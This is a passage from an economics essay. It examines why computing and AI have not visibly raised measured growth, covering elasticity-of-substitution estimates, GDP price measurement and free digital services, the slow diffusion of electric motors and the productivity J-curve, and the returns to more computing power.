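Most estimates of σ measure substitution between capital and labor, whereas σ in Jones and Tonetti's model measures substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many earlier estimates by Gechert and colleagues, which supports an average of 0.3, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, and argue that all of these overstate the σ in their model. In the model, labor or machines can do any given task, and firms respond to cheaper machines by using more of them on the tasks that machines already do and by shifting more tasks from labor to machines. Estimates for capital and labor include both responses, but σ between tasks includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as an upper limit and choose 0.3.

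The published estimates are less settled than this selection suggests. Nordhaus's survey of the literature includes several below 1, but also estimates of about 1.2 from Berndt (1976) and about 1.25 from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014). Nordhaus's own estimates from American data for 1948 to 2014 were 1.08 if technical progress was assumed to favor neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if it could steadily favor one of them. Labor's share of income was fairly stable for much of that time, which is equally consistent with a σ of about 1 and with a lower σ whose effect technical progress happened to offset. Nordhaus concluded that σ was near 1 and that the data could not show whether it was above or below.

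A bigger difficulty is that none of these estimates is specific to computing. IT equipment earns about 3 percent of business income, while capital of all kinds earns more than a third, so the estimates mostly reflect how firms trade off workers against buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery. They may not hold for computers, which, unlike warehouses, can sometimes replace clerks.

The IT share provides a rough check on the value of 0.3. If computing equipment became 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else, Nordhaus's formula with σ = 0.3 implies that the share would have fallen from 4.3 percent in 2000 to 0.9 percent by 2023. It actually fell to 3.0 percent, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.84. The two values need not conflict, because businesses kept finding new tasks for computers, which raised the share while falling prices reduced it. But a forecast that used 0.3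 and a fixed set of tasks would have greatly underestimated computing's share of income.

### Direct evidence on computing

Nordhaus also estimated σ for information capital directly by comparing changes in its share of the value of all business and residential capital with changes in its relative price. The estimates measure how readily investors substitute information capital for other capital, not for labor.

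| Type of capital | 1965–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communications equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

For equipment, the estimate of σ starts well above 1, falls past 1 in the 1990s and ends well below it. The income share rose until about 2000 and then fell. One plausible explanation is that businesses were still discovering uses for computers in the early decades and had adopted the most valuable ones by 2000. The method attributes every change in the share to the change in price, so new uses for computers raise the estimate of σ. This probably inflates the figures for software most, because its share grew quickly while its measured price fell slowly. Nordhaus found only one major earlier study of the question, by Dewan and Min in 1997. It estimated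 σ at slightly above 1, but too imprecisely to rule out values below 1.

Evidence from consumers is also mixed. Nordhaus used official data on up to 90 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 to test whether categories gained or lost spending share when their relative prices fell. Over the whole period to 2012, a 10 percent fall in relative price went with a fall of about 4 percent in the share, which implies a σ of roughly 0.56. The relationship was strongest from 1948 to 1969 and close to zero from 1969 to 1990. It reversed from 1990 to 2013, with an implied σ of 1.17, although the difference from 1 could be due to chance.

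These tests assume that prices fall because of technology and that rising incomes do not shift spending toward goods whose prices are rising. Richer households tend to spend a larger share of their budgets on health care, whose relative price has also risen, which would make σ look lower than it is.

Nordhaus then looked at six kinds of information technology that consumers bought between 1990 and 2012. Prices fell in all six, but the share of spending rose in only three. Information equipment, which includes home computers, became 21.1 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods, and its share of spending grew by 4.7 percent a year. The share formula gives a σ of about 1.2 for this category. Video equipment became 11.1 percent cheaper each year and its share fell, which gives a σ of about 0.8. Spending on internet access grew so quickly that the formula would give a σ above 5, mostly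 because hardly any household could buy it in 1990.

Households and firms therefore seem to have responded differently to falling prices. American households spent a growing share of their budgets on computers, while firms have spent a shrinking share of theirs on equipment since 2000. For business equipment in the past quarter century, the direct evidence supports a σ somewhat below 1, but not as low as 0.3. For software and consumer computers, it leans toward a σ above 1.

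### If σ were above 1

If σ were above 1 only for consumers, they would shift their spending toward information goods, and consumption growth would rise toward, but not above, the productivity growth rate of those goods. In Nordhaus's example, that rate is 10 percent a year.

Production would have no such limit, because the economy produces computing equipment. As computing's share of income approached 100 percent, scarce labor would hold back output less and less, and output would rise in proportion to the stock of computing. Firms would invest part of that output in more computing, and because each year's machines would be better than the last, growth would keep speeding up.

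Nordhaus simulated such an economy with a constant labor force, a σ of 1.25 and technical progress that made capital 10 percent more effective each year. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent, and becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise, by 200 percent a year in year 80, even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

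An economy with σ above 1 could run for decades before anyone noticed growth accelerating, so half a century of steady growth is weak evidence that σ is below 1. The income share is better evidence because it would start rising immediately. With a σ of 1.25 and a 10 percent gap, IT equipment's share would have risen from 4.3 percent in 2000 to about 7.4 percent by 2023, but it fell.

A low σ limits growth only while there are essential tasks that machines cannot do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, once machines can do every task more cheaply than people, growth can become explosive at any value of σ.

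## Measurement: how much output the statistics miss

Computing's small share of income explains why measured growth stayed steady, but only if the measurements are right. They depend on price indexes, and prices are hardest to measure for products that improve every year or cost their users nothing. Some economists think output growth did rise but official statistics missed it.

### How statisticians calculate real GDP

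Statisticians cannot add a number of computers to a number of haircuts, so they add up what people spend and then remove the effect of changing prices. If spending on computers rises by 5 percent in a year and their measured price falls by 15 percent, the measured quantity rises by about 24 percent. If the price actually fell by 25 percent, the quantity rose by 40 percent. A price index that falls too slowly therefore understates output growth.

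Statisticians also have to adjust prices for quality. Suppose this year's laptop costs $1,000, the same as last year's, but has extra memory that buyers value at $100. Adjusted for quality, the price has fallen by 10 percent. Statisticians work out how much buyers pay for memory, speed and other features by comparing the prices of many models, a method called hedonic regression.

The last step is to combine all goods into one total, which can depend heavily on the choice of prices. For example, in an economy that produces only haircuts and computing, the price of computing might fall by a factor of 1,000 over 20 years, roughly halving every two years.

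| | First year | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 90 at $10 | 108 at $10 |
| Computing | 100 units at $1 | 100,000 units at $0.001 |

At the first year's prices, output grows from $1,000 to $101,080, or 101-fold. At the last year's prices, it grows from $900.10 to $1,180, or 1.3-fold, because 100,000 units of computing are worth only $100.

BEA switched to a chained index in 1996 to avoid choosing between the two. Its statisticians calculate growth from each year to the next at both years' prices, take the geometric mean, and multiply the yearly results together. In the example, chained output grows about 2.2-fold. Computing's weight each year is close to its share of that year's spending, which falls only from 10 to 8.5 percent.

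### Wentworth's argument about goods that become cheap

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argues that real GDP figures conceal technological revolutions. American real GDP has grown roughly sixfold since 1960, which strikes Wentworth as far too little for a period that produced laptops, smartphones and the internet. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, but all the transistors in the world in 1960 were worth almost nothing at recent prices, so the growth in transistors since then adds little to real GDP measured at those prices. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology changed least, and that it would look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI.

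The calculation at the last year's prices works this way, but BEA's does not. BEA uses a chained index, which values growth in computing during the 1960s at 1960s prices, whatever reference year statisticians choose later. Wentworth mentions the switch to chaining and still considers the argument a good guide over long periods. But a good loses weight in a chained index only when buyers spend a smaller share of their money on it. In the example, people still spend $100 on computing after it becomes 1,000 times cheaper, so it keeps most of its weight. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, spending on computing would drop to about $4 and its weight to a third of 1 percent.

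Business computing equipment is between these two cases, because its share of income has fallen slowly since 2000. Wentworth is therefore right that real GDP consists overwhelmingly of other goods, but this is because people spend most of their money on them.

A low weight can also be correct. People buy a good until one more unit is worth only what it costs, so the price measures how much they value having slightly more. If spending shares never change, as when the elasticity is 1, adding up many of these small gains gives the right answer over any length of time. Otherwise the long-run total is harder to interpret. The economist Philip Trammell argues that real GDP is a poor index of technological progress over long periods, though it agrees well with intuitive ideas of prosperity in comparisons between regions or over a few years.

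Chaining does leave a gap when a product is new. Cell phones had no price in the year before they existed, so the index can include them only after they have been on sale for a while. VCRs and cell phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*

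### Why the error must have grown

Measurement error can explain why recorded growth stayed steady only if the error grew as computers spread. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth every year since 1870, true growth would have been 3 percent instead of 2, but still steady. Sizable errors existed before most people had internet access. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the consumer price index, estimated that the index missed at least 0.5 percentage points a year of quality improvement in new goods.

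Most tests of the mismeasurement explanation concern the slowdown that began around 2004, just before smartphones and social media spread. Labor productivity growth in American business fell from 3.3 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4 percent in 2004–14. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24 percent, higher. To explain the whole shortfall, the measurement error would have to have grown by 1.8 percentage points a year.

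Mismeasurement is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because growth slowed in manufacturing, wholesaling and retailing, where output is comparatively easy to measure. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf also checked whether the economy's shift toward services, which are harder to measure, could be responsible. When they recalculated TFP growth with each industry's weight fixed at its 1987 value, the result hardly changed.

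### Prices of computers and software

Official price indexes understate how fast IT prices fall. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf built alternative indexes from detailed studies of particular products. In 1995–2004 the official index for computers and related equipment fell by 19 percent a year and the alternative by 27 percent. In 2004–14 the official index fell by 7 percent a year and the alternative by 19 percent, so the error grew.

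Part of the problem was that the official quality adjustment relied on technical features such as clock speed, which is a weaker guide to performance now that chips have several processors. When researchers used scores on standard performance tests instead, their estimate of processor prices fell over 20 percentage points a year faster than the official one between 2000 and 2013. Statisticians also missed the savings that firms made by switching from American computers to imported ones. From 2010 the official price of personal computers fell no faster than the average price that firms paid, which implies that it included no adjustment for better quality.

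This price error grew, but its effect on GDP shrank because manufacturing moved abroad. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. When a firm buys an imported computer, a price error distorts investment and imports by the same amount, so the errors cancel out in GDP.

The table shows the published growth of labor productivity in American business, in percent a year, and how many percentage points each correction adds. Each correction includes the ones above it.

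| | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published growth | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| Correcting computers and communications equipment | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Also correcting software and specialized equipment | +0.21 | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| Also counting training, design, branding and similar investment | +0.30 | +0.49 | +0.18 |

The corrections are largest for the years of fast growth, so they make the slowdown about 0.3 percentage points larger. The corrections for software are the least certain, because few studies of software prices exist. This matters because software made up almost half of IT investment by 2004–14. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf therefore assumed, as an extreme case, that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than reported, but only after 2004. This assumption added just 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth.

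TFP changes even less, because better computers count as both output and capital. If statisticians miss *q* points of annual growth in investment, true output grows faster by *q* times investment's share of output. In the long run capital also grows *q* points faster, which raises its contribution to output growth by *q* times capital's share of income. Capital's share of income is larger than investment's share of output, so true TFP growth is slightly lower than measured.

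These tests begin in 1978, but the puzzle dates from the 1940s, and a rough calculation can cover the earlier years. The most generous alternative index for IT prices fell 4.1 percentage points a year faster than the official one in 1947–78 and 5.1 points faster in 1995–2004. Between those periods, IT rose from 12 to 31 percent of business investment. Multiplying the gap by the share gives 0.5 points of missed investment growth a year in the first period and 1.6 in the second. Business investment is about an eighth of GDP, so the error in annual GDP growth rose by less than 0.15 points, even if all the equipment was made in the United States.

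Nordhaus found that businesses bought 77 percent of the IT goods and services sold in the United States in 2002. Errors in measuring these purchases should hide little growth, because the benefits appear in the businesses' own output. If airlines had far better computers than statisticians recorded, for example, their measured TFP would have risen quickly. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in industry data for 1987–2014 and found no general acceleration outside IT.

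Consumers' IT purchases came to about 2.5 percent of GDP. As an upper limit, Nordhaus assumed that statisticians had underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. A working paper version gives the effect on total growth as 0.025 points a year, but the correct figure is 0.25, which is 10 percent of 2.5 percent. That effect is not negligible, but it is only about a seventh of the slowdown after 2004, and it would explain that much only if the whole error had appeared after 2004.

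### Free digital services

A free search engine counts toward GDP only through its advertising. Statisticians treat what advertisers pay as a cost of producing the goods and services they advertise, as they have long done with broadcast television, and the searches add nothing to measured household consumption.

One remedy is to count free content as consumption, valued at what advertisers pay for it. According to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, this raises productivity growth by less than 0.01 percentage points a year because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of GDP. Improvements in internet connections that official prices miss add 0.01 points a year in 1995–2004 and 0.04 in 2004–14. The convenience and wider choice of online shopping add 0.02 and 0.04 in the same periods. GDP may also capture some of the benefit of free services through related sales. Marginal Revolution's *Are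 we undermeasuring productivity gains from the internet?* (2019) gives the example of musicians who offer songs free online to sell more concert tickets.

*The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) finds a larger effect and also covers company websites, apps and other content that firms provide as marketing. It treats the exchange as barter, in which users supply attention or personal data and receive content. The content is valued at its cost of production, the usual method in national accounts for things without a market price. American firms provided $951 billion of marketing content and $538 billion of advertising-supported media in 2025, but businesses use much of this content, and the totals include some spending on sales staff and printing.

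Counting the free media that consumers use raises GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points a year in 1929–95, 0.09 in 1995–2022 and 0.22 in 2022–25. The error has grown, as it must if mismeasurement is to explain the steady growth, but it grew by only 0.05 points between the first two periods. Earlier generations also had free media that GDP left out. Television went from almost nothing in 1948 to Americans' most important leisure activity by 1995.

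Estimates of the missing output depend heavily on how researchers weight free content. Digital content is only about 3 percent of the economy by cost, but Americans spend nearly a third of their time online. Weighting it by time would greatly raise total factor productivity growth, but GDP weights everything else by prices and costs, so the total would mix incompatible measures.

### Benefits that GDP was never meant to count

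GDP records what people pay for a good, which can be much less than the good is worth to them. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. GDP can fall while consumer surplus rises, as when readers replace a printed encyclopedia with Wikipedia. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives photography as another example. In 2000 people took 80 billion photos at about 50 cents each, and in 2021 they took 1.6 trillion at almost no cost. By those figures, about $40 billion of annual spending disappeared worldwide while the number of photos rose 20-fold.

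Simon Kuznets, who created the American accounts used to measure GDP, warned in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from them (UNSW BusinessThink, *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*).

To estimate the surplus from free services, Brynjolfsson and several coauthors ran online experiments that offered people money to give up a service for a period. The share who accept at each price shows how much users value the service. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019) used such valuations to build a version of GDP that includes consumer benefits, and calculated that Facebook alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth on this measure.

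Other researchers value free services by the time people spend on them. Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated in 2014 that free digital services brought Americans an average of $25 billion a year in additional benefits from 2002 to 2011. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf calculate that this equals 0.3 percentage points of annual growth in business output, about a sixth of the slowdown. They object to adding it to productivity because people produce most of the benefit with their own leisure time, as they do when playing soccer with their children. Americans aged 15 and over spend only 15 percent of their time working, so GDP excludes much that they value, with or without the internet.

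Other facts also count against mismeasurement as the cause of the slowdown. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that produced or used a lot of IT. Estimates of the surplus from internet technologies also fell far short of the $3 trillion in output lost to the slowdown each year, or $9,200 per American by Syverson's calculation. For mismeasurement to explain even a modest part of the lost output, output in the industries that make IT and provide IT services would have had to grow several times as fast as reported.

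Syverson then considered whether firms were paying workers to make products that they gave away. If so, national income would exceed measured GDP. It did on average after 2004, but the gap had opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

Leonard Nakamura, one of the three economists who made the barter estimates, has also argued for a much larger error. According to the Philadelphia Fed, he put growth in real GDP per person at about 3 percent a year from 2007 to 2017, compared with an official 1 percent, though the estimate is uncertain. Even if it is right, it does not show that growth sped up. Nakamura's data suggest that official figures already missed about one percentage point a year between 1983 and 1995, so only one of the two missing points is new. Adding that point to the official figure gives 2 percent, the long-run average.

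### How AI services enter GDP

How GDP counts an AI service depends on who pays for it. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption and counts directly. A service that a firm buys and uses up in production is an input, which raises GDP only if the firm produces more with it. A free chatbot adds nothing to measured consumption, even if it is as useful as a paid one.

Nakamura and colleagues treat free chatbots as marketing for the paid versions and count what they cost to provide. They estimate that missed growth rose to 0.22 points a year in 2022–25 and attribute the jump mainly to AI. That figure depends on assuming that AI content became 41 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. They calculated this decline by averaging the price of cloud computing, which had been fairly stable, with a software price based on the size of AI training datasets, which doubled every eight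 months. In effect, a model trained on twice as much data counts as twice as much software, though users may not find it twice as useful. Nakamura and colleagues describe their estimates as preliminary and expect the price to fall more slowly in the future.

Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, which *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes. The American users they surveyed valued a month's access at $98 on average. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.33 percent of GDP. If all of this surplus appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it added about 0.17 points a year to growth in a measure that includes it. The surplus has probably increased since then as more people use better models. But even in such a measure, it would have to rise by about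 $300 billion every year to add a full point to annual growth.

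## Delay: how long a new technology takes to raise output

If measurement error is too small to explain why growth stayed steady, computers may have needed more time to raise output. Firms can take decades to reorganize around a major invention, and it adds little to output until they do.

Economists call a technology general-purpose if firms use it across the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts its users to make further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in 1995. Steam engines, electricity and computers are all examples. These technologies take time to raise output because their users have to change how they work. A retailer that buys computers still has to redesign its ordering, retrain its staff and adapt its software, and at first nobody knows which changes will be profitable.

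### The electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for delay by comparing computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He pointed out that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened the first power stations, so an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about electricity.

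Most nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

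Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. The final arrangement was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, which removed the need for shafts. By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for large tools, but some people still defended group drive in 1926.

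The table combines figures from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), and Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
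| 1929 | 78% |

According to David and Wright, manufacturers were slow to adopt electric power mainly because their old factories still worked. Replacing them was not profitable, so manufacturers often just added motors to existing equipment. Electricity from utilities also stayed expensive until about 1914–17. Giving each machine its own motor (unit drive) took five to seven times as much motor capacity as using one motor for a group of machines (group drive), because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

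Devine estimates that driving machinery made up only about a twentieth of production costs, so cheaper power alone could not have saved much. But in 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that manufacturers who switched to electric drive often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Without shafts, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. Crocker was an enthusiast, and the reports came from firms that had chosen to switch, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

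Still, the example shows a gap in the argument from computing's small share of income, because that share does not include the gain from reorganizing production around computing.

The gain showed up in the 1920s. TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year in 1909–19 and 5.3 percent a year in 1919–29. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electrification was one candidate and expensive labor was another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of the two. Japan, which was electrifying at the same time, had a milder surge, with manufacturing TFP growth rising from 2.2 percent a year in 1908–20 to 4.3 percent in 1920–30.

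### From motors to computers

In 2000 David used estimates by Jorgenson and Stiroh to compare the spread of computers with that of electric motors. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. By this measure, computers were about as widespread in the late 1980s, when Solow made his remark, as motors had been at the start of the century.

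David also argued that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after half of production has switched to it. For example, a new method might need 20 percent less labor and capital for the same output and take 20 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of production, following an S-shaped curve.

| Share of production using the new method | Total gain in productivity |
|---|---|
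| From 0 to 10% | 2.0% |
| From 10 to 90% (20 years) | 19.5% |
| From 90 to 100% | 2.5% |

The first tenth of a new technology's adoption may take many years and adds almost nothing to growth. Growth is then about 0.9 percentage points a year higher for two decades, peaking at 1.2 points when 53 percent of production has switched to the technology. Once adoption is complete, productivity is 25 percent higher than it would have been without it.

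Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices, so the slow spread of motors was a poor guide to computers. David replied that the price of computer services, which includes software, fell by only 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93. The price of electric power fell by 6.8 percent a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10 percent a year in 1912–20. Triplett thought the figure for computers understated the fall. David's main answer, which does not rely on prices, is that the speed of the change depends on how hard it is to alter everything else in the business. Many firms, for instance, used their first personal computers as terminals for the mainframes they already owned, which added equipment without changing the work, much as group drive had done.

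David did not think the comparison could predict when, or whether, computers would raise growth. The close match between the two rates of adoption might be a coincidence, and the outcome would depend on what firms and governments did.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing also distorts the productivity figures. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology first build assets that national accounts mostly leave out, such as new procedures and trained staff. Measured productivity is too low while firms build these assets and too high once they use them.

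Suppose a bakery with ten bakers makes 1,000 loaves a day and replaces its ovens with a new kind at the same cost. For a year one baker develops recipes for the new ovens and trains the others, so the bakery makes 900 loaves a day and its recorded output per baker falls by 10 percent. The recipes are an asset, but nobody records them as output. The next year all ten bakers use the new recipes and make 1,100 loaves a day, so recorded output per baker rises by 22 percent. If statisticians had counted the recipes as output worth the 100 lost loaves a day, they would have recorded no change in the first year and a rise of 10 percent in the second.

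For a whole economy, in the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in TFP growth. With one kind of capital it is

*true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)*

where *m* is the unrecorded investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment, *s* is recorded investment as a share of output, *g_I* is the growth rate of that investment, and *g_K* is the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose that firms spend 2 percent of output on computers, that each dollar goes with two dollars of unrecorded investment, and that true TFP growth is always 1 percent a year.

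| Phase | Growth of investment | Growth of capital stock | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Later | 2% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Settled | 4% | 4% | 1.0% |

In the settled phase, firms still make unrecorded investments, but the output and input that statisticians miss grow at the same rate, so the errors cancel out.

Since nobody records these assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer their value from the stock market. They compare each firm's market value with its recorded assets. If the gap is larger at firms with more computers, they attribute the difference to unrecorded assets that go with computers. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, though with a wide margin of error. The method can overstate these assets, because share prices also reflect market power and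 investors' optimism.

Counting the assets tied to hardware and software raises American TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official level. In a revised working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 and found the effect stronger for software than for hardware. The two figures imply that official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year between 2004 and 2017. Labor productivity growth fell by about 1.6 percentage points after 2004, so even if the statistics had missed no growth before then, the J-curve would explain only about a fifth of the slowdown.

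### The boom of 1995–2004 and its end

David's argument implied that a productivity boom could arrive late, as it did in 1995–2004, when American labor productivity grew by 2.85 percent a year, according to *Computer Saturation and the Productivity Slowdown* (Azar 2022), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Delay does not explain all of the boom. Byrne and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the acceleration came from faster progress in making IT, which did not require buyers to reorganize.

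Productivity growth then fell to 1.27 percent a year in 2005–15, and most other rich countries slowed too. Azar argues that electronics had by then spread to almost every industry that could use them. In this account, firms choose among recipes for making their products, and size and weight limit the ingredients. A 4,000-pound car cannot contain a 5,500-pound supercomputer, but it has room for a half-pound GPS unit and dozens of small chips. As electronics shrank, more recipes became possible. Azar estimated how many by combining data on product weights with tables of what industries buy from each other. In manufacturing, the number of new recipes peaked in the 1970s, because airplanes and industrial machines were large enough to hold bulky computers. In other industries it peaked in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after desktop and portable machines had arrived.

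Azar then estimated how much industries' productivity rose as their possible combinations increased. Miniaturization accounts for 11.74 percent of American productivity growth between 1960 and 2020, and for 14.22 percent between 1985 and 2005, when most of its gains came. After the mid-2000s its contribution was negligible. Azar concludes that saturation explains a large part of the slowdown, but the estimates support a smaller role. Even 14.22 percent of the boom's 2.85 percent annual growth is only 0.4 points, a quarter of the subsequent fall in growth. The model also covers only the gains from fitting electronics into more products, and leaves out what firms gain from better software on machines they already have.

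### A one-time gain

A new technology stops adding to growth once it is fully adopted, though output stays at a higher level. In the S-curve example, productivity ends 25 percent higher but then grows no faster than before. American factories followed the same pattern. Their TFP growth fell from 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s to just under 2 percent in 1929–37, although the Depression makes those years hard to judge. The computer boom was also temporary. Output per hour grew 2.85 percent a year for ten years, which left it about 17 percent higher than if it had grown 1.27 percent a year.

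A lag can therefore explain why computers raised growth in the late 1990s and not in the 1970s, but not why growth has stayed near 2 percent over the whole period since the 1940s. By 2005 most offices had computers and most firms had had years to adapt to them, yet growth over the next decade was among the slowest on record. Delay could explain that decade too only if firms were still at an early stage of adoption half a century after the first commercial computers.

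Computing kept improving after firms reorganized, and each improvement added something to output. But the size of those later gains depends on computing's share of income, which is small and, for equipment, falling.

### Later waves

One reply is that computing consists of several technologies, and the delay starts again with each new one. Firms that had adapted to personal computers then had to adapt to the internet, to cloud computing (renting computing power and software over the internet), and now to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat AI as a new general-purpose technology with its own J-curve, though they found its effect on measured productivity was still small in 2017.

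In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American factories and found that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021. Use was more common at plants with cloud computing and prediction software, but not at plants that merely had older computer systems on site, which suggests that the earlier investment in computers had not prepared factories for AI.

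Adopting AI also seems to have lowered plants' output at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, December 2025 draft) compares plants that used AI to different extents, adjusting for their size, other technology and management. Total factor productivity (TFP) was 1.33 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of AI use, which is a typical difference between plants. Firms that expect to benefit are more likely to adopt AI, which could hide part of the loss, so the paper also estimates the effect on plants whose decision to adopt depended on having staff with AI skills. Their loss was about 44 percent. McElheran and colleagues warn that this figure does not apply to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

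Part of the productivity loss at factories using AI was real. These factories held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, and older plants dropped some useful management routines. Dropping those routines accounts for about half of the TFP loss at older plants. In the J-curve of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, output only appears to fall, because firms are producing assets that nobody records.

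Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. These results cover only surviving businesses, and the data do not record when each plant adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasts. They also apply to the AI of 2021, mostly systems for prediction and machine vision, not the language models that came later.

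Even if each wave of computing technology raises output, repeated waves would lift long-run growth above its historical rate only if they were larger or came faster than earlier waves, such as steam, electricity and the internal combustion engine. In the S-curve example, a new wave of the same size would have to arrive every 25 years to keep growth about 0.9 points higher.

The delay explanation is also hard to test. David and Wright noted that economists had named so many general-purpose technologies that history might not be long enough to contain them all. If every new product starts another adjustment period, delay can explain any slow decade. To test the explanation, economists would have to specify in advance which technology is spreading, how far it has spread, and when the gains should appear, as David tried to do for computers.

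## Diminishing returns in using computers and in research

Even a firm that has fully adapted to computers may gain less from each doubling of computing power than from the last. For example, ten times the computing power might make a forecast only slightly more accurate. Research also has diminishing returns if each new advance takes more people to find, and this affects the progress of computing itself.

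### What ten times the computing buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the returns to using more computing power in five fields. Most studies measure computers by what firms spend on them, but this one counts the operations they perform. The researchers collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Go programs since 1990, American government weather forecasts since the 1970s, entries in a contest to predict protein shapes, and exploratory offshore wells drilled by the oil company BP. In each field they fitted a line in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to performance.

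| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing | Growth of computing used, per year | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 95% | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33°F less | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true shape, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 145% | 87% |
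| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

Much of this pattern comes from the problems themselves. If a chess player always has ten possible moves, a program has to consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in every direction takes eight times as much computing.

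For three-day weather forecasts, the fitted line is

*error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing)*

with computing in billions of operations per second. At one billion operations the error is 5.0°F, and at a million times as many it is 3.0°F. The actual error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The agency's computing grew tenfold about every five and a half years, which took roughly 0.06°F off the error each year. A forecaster with one billion operations per second who adds another billion reduces the error by 0.1°F. Someone who already has a million billion and adds the same amount reduces it by about a seven-millionth of a degree. Taking off one more full degree would require about a thousand times as much computing.

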